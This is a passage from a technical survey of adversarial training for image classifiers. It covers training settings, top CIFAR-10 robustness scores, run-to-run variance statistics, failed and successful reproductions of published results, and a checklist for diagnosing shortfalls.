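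The learning-rate schedule may also need rechecking. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments with extra images, a schedule with two sudden cuts beat a cosine schedule by 0.5 points on a WRN-28-10. On a WRN-70-16 with weight averaging, the cosine schedule was better by 0.2 points. Both differences are small, and the two comparisons differ in more than network size.

Weight decay can stay at 5 × 10⁻⁴, the best of the common values for both of Pang and colleagues' WideResNets.

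### Replacing only the last layer

A network's final layer usually takes the inner product of its internal features with one weight vector per category. Wang compared this with a layer that picks the category whose centre is nearest to the features in Euclidean distance. In ordinarily trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, the distance version kept much more of its accuracy under a small attack. Wang attributes this to inner products changing proportionally more than distances when an attacker shifts the features.

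That cannot be the whole explanation, because an ordinary final layer could reproduce every nearest-centre decision exactly. With features z and centres wᵢ, the squared distance is ‖z‖² − 2z·wᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖². The first term is the same for every category, so choosing the nearest centre means choosing the largest value of z·wᵢ − ‖wᵢ‖²/2, which is an inner product plus a constant. Any real gain must come from the features the network learns when it trains with distances. An apparent gain could also come from gradients that make the attack less effective.

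Wang's full method mixes fixed centres with others computed from the current batch, and it fine-tunes only the classifier of a network that has already had adversarial training. It adds to the standard recipe and is not a reason to choose a different network.

### ImageNet, transformers and ConvNeXt

The recipe changes more on ImageNet. Networks usually process its images at 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image has, so ten attack steps per image usually require too much computation. Taking two steps instead cuts the computation by nearly three quarters.

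In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained this way with two steps of adaptive PGD. They compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with several design choices taken from transformers. Both normally begin by cutting the image into patches and processing each one in a single operation. Replacing that operation with a few small convolutions made both more robust, as did starting from weights trained on clean images and using heavy augmentation. Their largest ConvNeXt reached 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

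Strong augmentation mostly hurt in Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, so this setting does not carry over from one recipe to the other. Transformers and ConvNeXt normalise each image separately and keep no running averages, so the choice between training and evaluation mode during the attack no longer arises.

Transformers can also be adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, but Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) concluded in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* that this requires both pre-training and SGD. They gained further robustness by randomly blocking the gradient through some attention layers and randomly removing the attack from some image patches.

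Adversarial training on ImageNet still commonly uses short attacks. Luo and colleagues, who also used two steps, report gains over matched baselines for convolutional networks and transformers. Xie and Yuille's models, trained with five steps, held up well under a much longer attack, but they did not train with as few as two steps, so two-step training still needs a strong test for gradient masking.

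### The highest CIFAR-10 scores

The top leaderboard entries now score far above plain PGD-AT, mainly because of data. All scores below are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WRN-34-20 | none | 56.86% |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | none | 57.20% |
| 2020 | WRN-28-10 | real | 62.80% |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | real | 65.88% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | synthetic | 70.69% |
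| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | synthetic | 73.71% |

The first four rows are Gowal and colleagues' final models. Their extra images came from a large collection of small web pictures and raised the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by 8.7 points. The choice of images mattered as well as their number. In a separate test with plain PGD-AT on a WRN-28-10, going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points, but going on to a million lowered it by 0.2 points, probably because the later images resembled CIFAR-10 less.

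The 2023 figure comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues), which used tens of millions of images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024). Its WRN-94-16 has about 366 million parameters, calculated from the layer sizes.

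Three rows use the same network, the WRN-70-16, and they span 13.5 of the 16.5 points between its score without extra images and the 2024 result. The larger network can explain at most the last three points, and probably fewer, since Bartoldson and colleagues also changed the synthetic data. This division is rough because the rows come from different code bases with different training methods, and a small network could not have benefited as much from so many images. In Gowal and colleagues' results with extra images, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 3.1 points.

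Computation is harder to separate from data, because attacking each additional training image takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. They found that earlier record holders had divided their computation badly, and they beat the previous best with 20% less computation in training and 70% less at test time. Debenedetti and colleagues had found in 2023 that extra computation helps less in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

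Later in 2024, *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues) raised the WRN-94-16's score to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in its activations, without retraining the network from scratch. Suppressing these variations can also make gradients less informative, so the method needs to be tested with attacks designed for it.

Bartoldson and colleagues' accuracy curves level off at about 90%, and reaching even the high eighties by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation. They also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some changes within 8/255 alter a small picture enough that its original label no longer fits.

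## How much the score varies from run to run

Many comparisons between networks and settings find differences of a point or less in robust accuracy, often from a single run of each. But the same program produces a different network when its random seed changes. The seed is a number that determines the starting weights, the order of the images, the crops and flips, and the attack's starting noise. On CIFAR-10, changing the seed typically moves the robust accuracy of PGD-AT by about 0.2 points, so a gap of a full point between two single runs is probably real, but a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance.

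### Repeated runs of one recipe

The largest set of repeated runs comes from Gowal and colleagues, who trained a WRN-28-10 ten times on CIFAR-10 alone and ten times with extra images. Wu and colleagues, in their work on soft labels, trained a ResNet-18 five times. In *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), Pan and Yao ran about twenty training methods three times each in one code base. Pan followed the same protocol for four runs of the one-step method with weight resets. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some categories have far fewer training images than others.

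| Source | Network and data | Runs | Attack | Robust | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 10 | Adaptive PGD and MultiTargeted | 50.80 ± 0.23% | 84.85 ± 1.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | The same, with extra images | 10 | Adaptive PGD and MultiTargeted | 58.41 ± 0.25% | 90.93 ± 0.25% |
| Wu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5 | PGD-100 | 52.6 ± 0.18% | – |
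| Pan and Yao | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3 | AutoAttack | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 85.35 ± 0.14% |
| Pan and Yao | The same, with weight averaging | 3 | AutoAttack | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 82.36 ± 0.32% |
| Pan | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, one-step | 4 | AutoAttack | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 79.68 ± 0.63% |
| *Long-tailed Adversarial Training* | ResNet-18, long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 5 | PGD | 22.31 ± 0.15% | 46.35 ± 0.27% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs. They agree well, considering how few runs most of them are based on. A standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The 0.08 for plain PGD-AT is therefore no evidence that its scores vary less than those of the version with weight averaging. With ten runs, the range for a measured value of 0.23 narrows to between 0.16 and 0.42.

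Almost none of this variation comes from randomness in the test attack. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) tested one of Gowal and colleagues' released networks three times and reported a spread of 0.01 points under AutoAttack and 0.04 under PGD.

### Why clean accuracy can vary more

In Gowal and colleagues' runs without extra images, clean accuracy varied five times as much as robust accuracy. The ten networks must have differed in their true clean accuracy, because the limited number of test images cannot explain this much variation. Even if every network had an independent 15% chance of getting each image wrong, the standard deviation of clean accuracy over 10,000 images would be only 0.36 percentage points.

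Early stopping is the most likely reason that clean accuracy varies more than robust accuracy between runs. It selects the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on 1,024 held-out images, but this measurement is noisy, so the selected epoch differs from run to run. The selected checkpoints all have similar robust accuracy because that is the selection criterion. Their clean accuracy can still differ, because it can change quickly around a learning-rate cut, where the best checkpoints in these runs were found.

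Gowal and colleagues also note that smoother learning-rate schedules depend less on early stopping and may give less noisy results. This fits Pan and Yao's PGD-AT runs, which used a smooth schedule and varied by only 0.14 points in clean accuracy. But the schedule cannot fully explain the variation, because in the same benchmark FGSM-CUAP, a one-step method that starts its attack from a change shared between images, varied by 2.10 points in clean accuracy and only 0.22 under AutoAttack.

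### What 10,000 test images can resolve

The test images are a sample, so another 10,000 images would give a slightly different score. For a network that is right with probability p on a random image, the standard error of the score on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 10,000, this is 0.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such networks tested on separate samples is 0.7 points.

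Papers normally test both networks on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. Only images that exactly one network gets right contribute to the difference between their scores. If these make up a share d of the n test images, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n), or 0.32 points for d = 10%.

It seems realistic that two runs would disagree on 10% of images. Pan recorded which of 500 images each of 16 networks that had not collapsed classified correctly under AutoAttack, and found an average Kendall correlation of 0.82 between networks. For yes-or-no outcomes at 50% accuracy, with the usual correction for ties, this means that two networks disagree on about 9% of the images. Two runs of a single recipe probably disagree on fewer.

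The variation between seeds may largely be this same sampling noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, used ordinary, non-adversarial training to train ResNets on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test set in half. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the lucky seeds had barely produced better networks.

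Jordan's explanation is that each network makes its mistakes almost independently from image to image. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, the variance of the score is then

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the experiment with 10,000 runs per setting. The variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy over all the pictures the test set might have contained, was at least five times smaller than the variance in test-set accuracy.

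The formula plausibly explains the variation in robust accuracy too. Two runs disagree on image i with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), so the variance of one run's score is d/2n. With d = 10%, the standard deviation is 0.22 points, almost exactly what Gowal and colleagues measured. The match is only suggestive, because d is a guess for those networks and Jordan's experiments did not include adversarial training. Jordan also found exceptions to the formula. Runs of only four epochs varied by 0.56 points where the formula gives 0.22, and unstable training produced networks that truly differed in quality. Gowal and colleagues' clean accuracy is evidently another exception. Anyone who saves the per-image results of several runs can test the formula directly.

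If it holds, seed noise and sampling error overlap, so adding them would count the same noise twice. The difference between two runs of one recipe has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.22, or 0.32 points, which equals the paired standard error above.

### Judging a gain of 0.4 points

Suppose a paper reports 51.2% for a new method and 50.8% for PGD-AT, from one run of each. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.33 points. The observed gain of 0.4 points is 1.2 times that, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.0 points. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would still score at least 0.4 points higher about 11% of the time.

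Counting images gives the same answer. A gain of 0.4 points is 40 images out of 10,000. If exactly one of the two networks is right on each of 1,000 images, the new one is right on 520 of them and the old one on 480. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times comes up heads at least 520 times about 11% of the time.

So the result slightly favours the new method, but is compatible with either no improvement or one of a full point. More runs would settle it. The table shows how many runs of each method are needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, if the true gain is as stated and the standard deviation is 0.23.

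| True gain | Runs of each method |
|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 3 |
| 0.4 points | 7 |
| 0.2 points | 22 |

Running each method seven times is practical on a small network. Training a PreActResNet-18 for 200 epochs takes eight hours on one consumer graphics card, so the fourteen runs needed to compare two methods take just under five days. Few groups would do that many runs on a large WideResNet, which is one reason to compare methods on the small network first.

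Larger gains can be detected with fewer runs. Wu and colleagues' soft labels raised average accuracy under PGD-100 across five runs from 52.6% to 54.91%, a gain more than twenty times the standard error of the difference.

Averaging over more runs reduces the variation from random seeds, but not the error from testing on the same 10,000 images. Suppose that runs of different methods disagree on 10% of images and runs of the same method disagree on 7%. The extra 3 percentage points reflect images that suit one method better, and they leave a standard error of √(0.03/10,000), or 0.17 points, in the difference between the methods' scores, however many runs are added. It is therefore hard to show that a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 is a general improvement.

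### Reporting the better of several runs

A researcher who trains twice and reports the higher test score gains σ/√π on average, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 0.23, this is 0.13 points. The best of three runs gains 0.19, the best of five 0.27 and the best of ten 0.35. Comparing the best of ten runs with a single run of the baseline would produce most of a 0.4-point improvement even if the new method were no better.

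Gowal and colleagues picked the better of their two networks per setting on held-out images, so 0.13 points is an upper limit on their gain from picking. If the two networks are equally good, as Jordan's results suggest, the held-out score doesn't predict which will score higher on the test set, and the expected gain is zero. The gain would approach 0.13 only if the seeds differed in true quality and the held-out score reflected the difference, and 1,024 images are mostly too few for that. The baseline's ± figures summarise ten runs, so other settings may have a slight advantage over it. This advantage could account for at most about 0.1 points of the 0.5-point gain from using sixteen attack steps instead of ten.

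### When the seed decides whether training works

A standard deviation of 0.2 points applies when every run succeeds. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the one-step method with a uniform random start varied by 5.33 points under AutoAttack. ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. With three runs, those figures could come from two networks near 47% and one near 3%, in which case the average would be far from every run's score.

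Pan lists the result for every seed, which is more informative. Without the weight resets, two of four runs reached about 50.7% under AutoAttack and the other two ended at 7.57% and 7.48%. In one of the failed runs, accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images stayed at 59% to the end, so the usual check during training did not reveal the collapse. Adding code to take extra measurements also changed which seeds collapsed, because it shifted the sequence of random numbers.

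Pan points out that the four successful runs with resets are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, because a method that fails 53% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 successes in a row.

Multi-step training can fail in this way too. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different seeds. A normal run scored 24.41% under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack, while an unstable run scored 28.72% and 10.42%. Choosing between these two networks by PGD-10 score would select the unstable one, which has about half the AutoAttack accuracy of the other.

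A run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under the gradient-free Square Attack, because a gap like this is a sign of gradient masking. The table shows how many of the ten runs at a learning rate of 0.1 were unstable.

| Penalty weight | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

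Lower learning rates also helped. With a penalty weight of 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. The original penalty weight of 6 is fairly safe, but one run in ten was still unstable at the usual batch size. At that rate, a researcher who did three runs would miss the problem 73% of the time. Li and colleagues found instability less likely on CIFAR-10, which has fewer categories.

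Li and colleagues attribute the instability to the TRADES penalty, which the network can lower by making the attack's gradients useless. In one unstable run, the penalty's gradient spiked repeatedly during epoch 102, while the clean loss's gradient stayed steady. Accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones. Some runs later recovered on their own. As a remedy, they add Gaussian noise to the images whenever a measure of how well the attack has converged passes a threshold.

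### Certified robustness

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report far larger differences in certified robustness, the share of images for which a verification program can prove that no allowed change alters the model's answer. They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST and counted how many of 100 images the program could certify within five minutes. At a budget of 0.007, the certified share averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points.

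The spread is partly due to the choice of budget. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so shifting a network's curve by just 0.001 changes its share by about 30 points. Networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966, so the differences between networks were still real. Le and Cao note that their spread exceeds the gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness. However, their networks had only ordinary training, and an image without a proof may still be robust, so the 28.9 points can't be used to estimate how much PGD-AT scores vary under attack.

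## Reproducing a published figure in another code base

Someone who wants to reproduce a published robust accuracy can retest the released weights, rerun the released code, or write a new program from the paper's description. Retesting the weights usually gives a score within a tenth of a point of the published one. In the best cases, new training programs have come within half a point of the original, but one careful attempt fell almost four points short.

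### Agreements within half a point

Gowal and colleagues used JAX, a numerical library from Google, while Rice and colleagues used PyTorch. The table compares their results and two others. Carmon and colleagues (2019) trained TRADES with 500,000 extra images. "Combined attacks" are the strong set of attacks that Gowal and colleagues ran on their own networks and the released ones.

| Method and network | Test | Original | Reproduction |
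|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, WRN-34-20 | Combined attacks | 53.38% (Rice and colleagues) | 52.91% (Gowal and colleagues) |
| PGD-AT, WRN-34-20 | AutoAttack | 53.42% (Rice and colleagues) | 53.26% (Pang and colleagues) |
| TRADES with extra images, WRN-28-10 | Combined attacks | 59.47% (Carmon and colleagues) | 59.45% (Gowal and colleagues) |
| PGD-AT, 18 layers | PGD-10 | 53.3% (Rice and colleagues) | 53.58% (Pang and colleagues) |

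The gap of 0.47 points in the first row could be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points between seeds, two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least 0.47 points about 15% of the time. The third row agrees to within two images out of 10,000, which is partly luck, since two runs would be that close only about 5% of the time. Gowal and colleagues also used Carmon and colleagues' images and labels, so this row tests the training program but not the preparation of the data.

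Pang and colleagues' results are less independent, because they built on code that Rice and colleagues and the TRADES group had released. Any undocumented choice in that code could affect both the original and the reproduction. In the last row, the networks differ slightly (PreActResNet-18 and ResNet-18), as do the training lengths (200 and 110 epochs). The close scores suggest that these differences matter little, though their effects could also cancel out.

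### Which WideResNet Rice and colleagues released

The first two rows are fair comparisons only if the released weights belong to a WRN-34-20. Rice and colleagues say their large network has depth 28 and width 10, but the AutoAttack leaderboard lists the released network as a WRN-34-20.

The leaderboard is almost certainly right. Weights load only into a network whose layers have matching shapes, so anyone who tests them has to build the correct architecture. Gowal and colleagues tested these weights and describe their own WRN-34-20 as having the same settings.

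The clean accuracies also differ. The released network classifies 85.34% of clean test images correctly, according to the leaderboard figures that Pang and colleagues reproduce. The best WideResNet checkpoint in Rice and colleagues' paper has a clean accuracy of 86.1% (reported as 13.9% error). Clean accuracy doesn't depend on a random attack, so the difference of about 76 images means that the two networks have different weights. Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 models and released only some of them. The released network may have come from their experiment that varied the width of the WideResNet.

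Anyone who trained a WRN-28-10 to match the released weights would see a shortfall caused by the architecture, not the training code. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 scored 50.80%, 2.6 points below the released network, while their WRN-34-20 was only half a point below it.

Counting parameters would reveal such a mix-up, but published counts can be wrong too. Pang and colleagues list 193.20 million parameters for a WRN-34-10 and 44.70 million for a ResNet-18, roughly four times what the layer sizes imply. The figures are probably sizes in megabytes, at four bytes per parameter. Someone relying on that table could mistake a WRN-34-20, which has 186 million parameters, for a WRN-34-10.

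### Why later runs beat the 2017 result

Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20. In 2020, Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported 57.7% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper. Most of this 11.9-point gain comes from the choice of checkpoint.

| Source of the difference | Points |
|---|---|
| Weaker attack code in the later test | 0.9 |
| Best checkpoint instead of the final one | 8.2 |
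| Ten test steps instead of twenty | about 1.6 |
| Weight decay, training attack, network and chance | about 1.2 |

With Rice and colleagues' own PGD code, the 57.7% fell to 56.8%. Their final checkpoint scored 48.6% under PGD-10, between the 50.0% and 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for seven and twenty steps. The third row is an estimate based on another network. Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT, and its accuracy fell by 1.6 points when they doubled the test steps from ten to twenty. A similar drop here would leave only 1.2 points of the 2.8-point gap between 48.6% and 45.8% to be explained by differences in training.

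These figures do not support Pang and colleagues' claim that Rice and colleagues' result is much higher than the original even without early stopping. The final checkpoints appear to differ by only about a point.

However, each setting's share of the gain depends on the order in which the settings change. According to Pang and colleagues' survey of training settings, the two recipes had the same batch size and learning-rate schedule, but Rice and colleagues used a higher weight decay and early stopping. When Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with the old weight decay and kept the best checkpoint, they got 48.72% under AutoAttack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2017 network's RobustBench score as 44%. Early stopping and the remaining differences therefore account for about 4.7 points, and raising the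 weight decay added another 3.5. The order matters because weight decay seems to have a much larger effect at the best checkpoint than at the end of training.

### An unexplained shortfall of 3.7 points

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out how robustness grows with computation. They varied the size of the WideResNet, the loss, the activation, the number of attack steps, weight averaging and the use of a million synthetic images. One combination of settings matched that of a network Gowal and colleagues published in 2021. It was a WRN-70-16 with GELU activations, trained for 400 epochs using TRADES, ten attack steps, weight averaging and the synthetic images. The 2021 paper reported 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92%. None of their 320 networks scored above 60.14%.

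They had written the training program from scratch on top of timm, a PyTorch library of image models, guided by the papers and the released code. They also followed advice from Rahul Rade's PyTorch re-implementation of Gowal and colleagues' 2020 study, such as not updating the batch-normalisation averages during the attack. After checking the code, architectures and settings again, they still could not find the cause.

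The 3.7-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than ten times the usual spread between two runs. Checkpoint selection does not explain it either, because Debenedetti and colleagues chose checkpoints on a subset of the test images, which should, if anything, have raised their score slightly.

They suggest that the method itself may be brittle, meaning that it depends on details of the training set-up that a faithful reimplementation can easily change. One failed reproduction is weak evidence for this, because the new program could contain an ordinary mistake. Gowal and colleagues had also come within 0.02 points of Carmon and colleagues' result with a similar combination of TRADES and extra images, so the combination is not always hard to reproduce. Showing that the method is brittle would require deliberately making small changes, one at a time, and measuring the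 effect of each.

Several details could account for part of the gap:

- **Activation.** In their 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues found SiLU the best activation and used it in their strongest networks. If they kept it in 2021, GELU was the wrong choice. Pang and colleagues got 52.21% under PGD-10 from a ResNet-18 with GELU, compared with 53.58% with ReLU and 54.30% with Softplus. They did not test SiLU, which has a shape similar to GELU's, so the cost of this substitution is uncertain.
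- **Length of an epoch.** In the 2020 study, 400 epochs meant 19,500 updates on batches of 1,024 images, half of them from CIFAR-10. That comes to 20 million images, or 400 times 50,000, with the extra images included in the count. A program that counted only the CIFAR-10 half would train for twice as long, which can lower robust accuracy.
- **Averaging and batch size.** Debenedetti and colleagues give an averaging decay of 0.995 but no batch size, so their average may cover a much shorter stretch of training than the original's.
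- **Learning rate and weight decay.** Their description of the set-up includes neither, so readers cannot compare them with the original.

An undetected difference of this kind seems more likely than a method that fails at the slightest change. The distinction matters less to someone who wants to use the method, because a difference that a careful search missed still lowered the score by 3.7 points. Training the same network on the same synthetic images with Rade's code would help locate the problem. A score near 63.6% would suggest that the problem is in the new program, while another low score would suggest that both PyTorch versions lack something the original had.

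The shortfall also affects the study's main result. Debenedetti and colleagues divided their range of training computation into 19 intervals, took the most robust network in each, and fitted the curve

accuracy = C · (computation)^α

They found an exponent of α = 0.01, so a hundred times more computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 100^0.01, or 1.047. The published score for the WRN-70-16 is 1.061 times theirs, so their shortfall on this one large network is at least as big as the whole rise they measured. The true exponent could be about twice as high if only their largest networks fell short, but it would not change if every network fell short by the same proportion. Even with an exponent of 0.02, ten times the computation would raise an accuracy of 60% by less than three points, so their conclusion that computation alone helps little would still hold.

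Repeating the largest run would have taken a lot of computing time. Debenedetti and colleagues put such a run at more than 16 days on four V100 graphics cards, or over 1,500 GPU-hours. The whole study took a little over 10,000 GPU-hours.

### PGD-AT versus TRADES

A reproduction can match a paper's numbers and still lead to a different conclusion. Rice and colleagues concluded that PGD-AT with early stopping does as well as TRADES. Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES does better, and so did Pang and colleagues when they used the same weight decay for both methods. The table shows TRADES's lead over PGD-AT in percentage points, with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for both. Pang and colleagues' figures come from runs at 8/255 with normalisation in train mode.

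| Network | Source | Clean | PGD-10 | Strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Pang and colleagues | −2.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| WRN-28-10 | Gowal and colleagues | −2.1 | – | +1.1 |
| WRN-28-10, extra images | Gowal and colleagues | −2.6 | – | +1.0 |
| WRN-34-10 | Pang and colleagues | −2.0 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| WRN-34-20 | Pang and colleagues | −1.1 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

TRADES beats PGD-AT in every row under the strong attacks (AutoAttack, for Pang and colleagues), but its average lead under PGD-10 is only 0.2 points. Rice and colleagues tested with PGD, so they could have found the two methods about equal even with the same weight decay. They also gave only PGD-AT the higher weight decay, which favoured it further. The two groups that found TRADES better used stronger attacks, and their results agree well across networks of different sizes.

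TRADES also has lower clean accuracy in every row, so someone who values clean and robust accuracy equally could reasonably prefer PGD-AT.

Rice and colleagues' more general point has held up. Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods came from comparing their best checkpoints with PGD-AT's final one. TRADES was one of these methods. Its paper describes 100 epochs with learning-rate cuts after epochs 75 and 90, but Rice and colleagues found that the released code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut. When they ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the first cut had the best test score.

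Even rerunning released code does not always reproduce the published score. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original weight decay and budget, and their network scored 1.2 points lower under AutoAttack than the released one. That gap is several times the usual variation between seeds, and its cause is unclear. The released network may have been the best of several runs, but that alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

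Larger effects have been easier to reproduce. Adding 500,000 images to PGD-AT raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points for Gowal and colleagues and by 6.5 for Rice and colleagues, though they used different networks and test attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a regression model to predict AutoAttack accuracy from the training settings, and the use of extra synthetic images was among its three most informative inputs, along with the loss and the number of parameters.

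### Weak baselines in new comparisons

A paper that introduces a new method usually reruns PGD-AT for comparison. If that rerun falls short of what PGD-AT normally achieves, the new method looks better than it is.

Pan and Yao used the same training settings for every method in their benchmark of fast training methods to avoid unfair comparisons. Yet their plain PGD-AT scored 44.33% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, while Pang and colleagues got 48.51%. Pan and Yao's clean accuracy was 2.8 points higher, and their PGD-10 accuracy was 5.2 points lower.

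The learning-rate schedule is a likely cause of the gap. Pan and Yao used a smooth one-cycle schedule, which raises the learning rate and then lowers it gradually to near zero. Rice and colleagues found that none of the smooth schedules they tried matched the best checkpoint from a schedule with sudden cuts. Pan and Yao's label smoothing of 0.4 is unlikely to explain the gap, since the same amount slightly raised Pang and colleagues' score.

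Weight averaging removed the deficit and brought PGD-AT to 50.49%. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but their results list PGD-AT with and without it, 6.2 points apart. They therefore seem to have trained the plain version without averaging and the fast methods with it.

The choice of baseline changes the conclusion. Pan later reused the benchmark's released scores, including the 44.33%, without retraining any of the older methods. Of the 19 fast methods Pan lists for CIFAR-10, 15 score above 44.33%, nine score above Pang and colleagues' 48.51%, and none reaches 50.49%. Pan includes the averaged version and acknowledges that it beats the new method on CIFAR-10. But a reader who looked only at the row labelled PGD-AT would conclude that most one-step methods are more robust than ten-step training.

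Publicly available networks vary just as widely. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed an attack that uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. It keeps an unclipped copy of the change to the image, adds each new gradient to that copy, and clips only when it computes a gradient or produces the final image. With seven attack steps at the usual budget, three released 18-layer networks scored 43.2%, 47.5% and 57.1% under ordinary PGD. The new attack lowered these scores by at most 0.4 points, so the scores depended far more on the network than on the attack.

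Yang and colleagues also report that training with their attack makes networks more robust than training with PGD. Comparing a paper's PGD baseline with established results is a useful check on any such claim. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 without extra data, PGD-AT should reach about 53% accuracy under PGD-10 and 48% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint. If the baseline is several points lower, it is unclear whether the new method would still help once the baseline is fixed.

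### Finding the cause of a shortfall

When a new run scores below the published figure, the fault may be in the test or in the training. Testing the released weights first shows which is at fault, and it takes hours rather than days.

1. Load the released weights, count the parameters and measure clean accuracy on all 10,000 test images. It should match the published value to within a few images. If it does not, the cause is probably the input scaling, the normalisation mode or a different set of weights.
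2. Run AutoAttack on the same weights. The score should be within about 0.1 points of the published one. A larger gap means that the test differs, and retraining will not fix it.
3. Test both the best and the final checkpoint of the new run with the same program. If weight averaging was on, test the averaged weights too, after recomputing their batch-normalisation statistics. Pan found that averaged weights with outdated statistics scored no better than guessing.
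4. Check the training attack on one batch. The largest change should be 8 brightness levels, and most colour values should have moved to the edge of the budget. On a robust network, Yang and colleagues measured 86.9% of values at the edge after seven PGD steps. A much lower share suggests that the step size is too small.
5. Print the learning rate, weight decay and batch size from the running program, since the configuration file may not match what the optimiser uses.
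6. If the original group released training logs, as Rice and colleagues did, compare the two runs epoch by epoch. A gap from the first epochs suggests an error in the attack or the data. A gap that appears after a learning-rate cut suggests a problem with the schedule or overfitting.
7. Change one suspected setting at a time on a small network, with at least two seeds for each setting.

Clean accuracy helps narrow down the cause, because different mistakes affect it differently. The table gives typical changes in percentage points on CIFAR-10. The figures come from different networks and attacks, so they are only a rough guide.

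| Difference from the original | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| **In the test** | | |
| AutoAttack instead of PGD-10 | 0 | −4 to −5 |
| Budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255 | 0 | about +0.4 |
| Budget not rescaled for normalised inputs | 0 | +20 or more |
| **In training** | | |
| Final checkpoint instead of the best | +0.5 | −5 to −8 |
| Weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 0 | up to −8 |
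| Batch size of 512 without a higher learning rate | +0.2 to +0.9 | −3 to −6 |
| Weaker training attack | +2 to +4 | −2 to −3 |
| Starting learning rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | – | −2 |
| First cut at epoch 60 instead of 100 | – | −0.7 |
| Normalisation in eval mode during the attack | +1 to +2 | −0.3 to +0.2 |
| Different random seed | up to ±1 | about ±0.2 |

The rows for the starting learning rate and the first cut come from Rice and colleagues, who tuned the schedule for a PreActResNet-18. They also varied the learning rate used after the first cut. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.006 reduced the robust error by 0.7 points, while raising it to 0.05 increased the error by 2.6 points.

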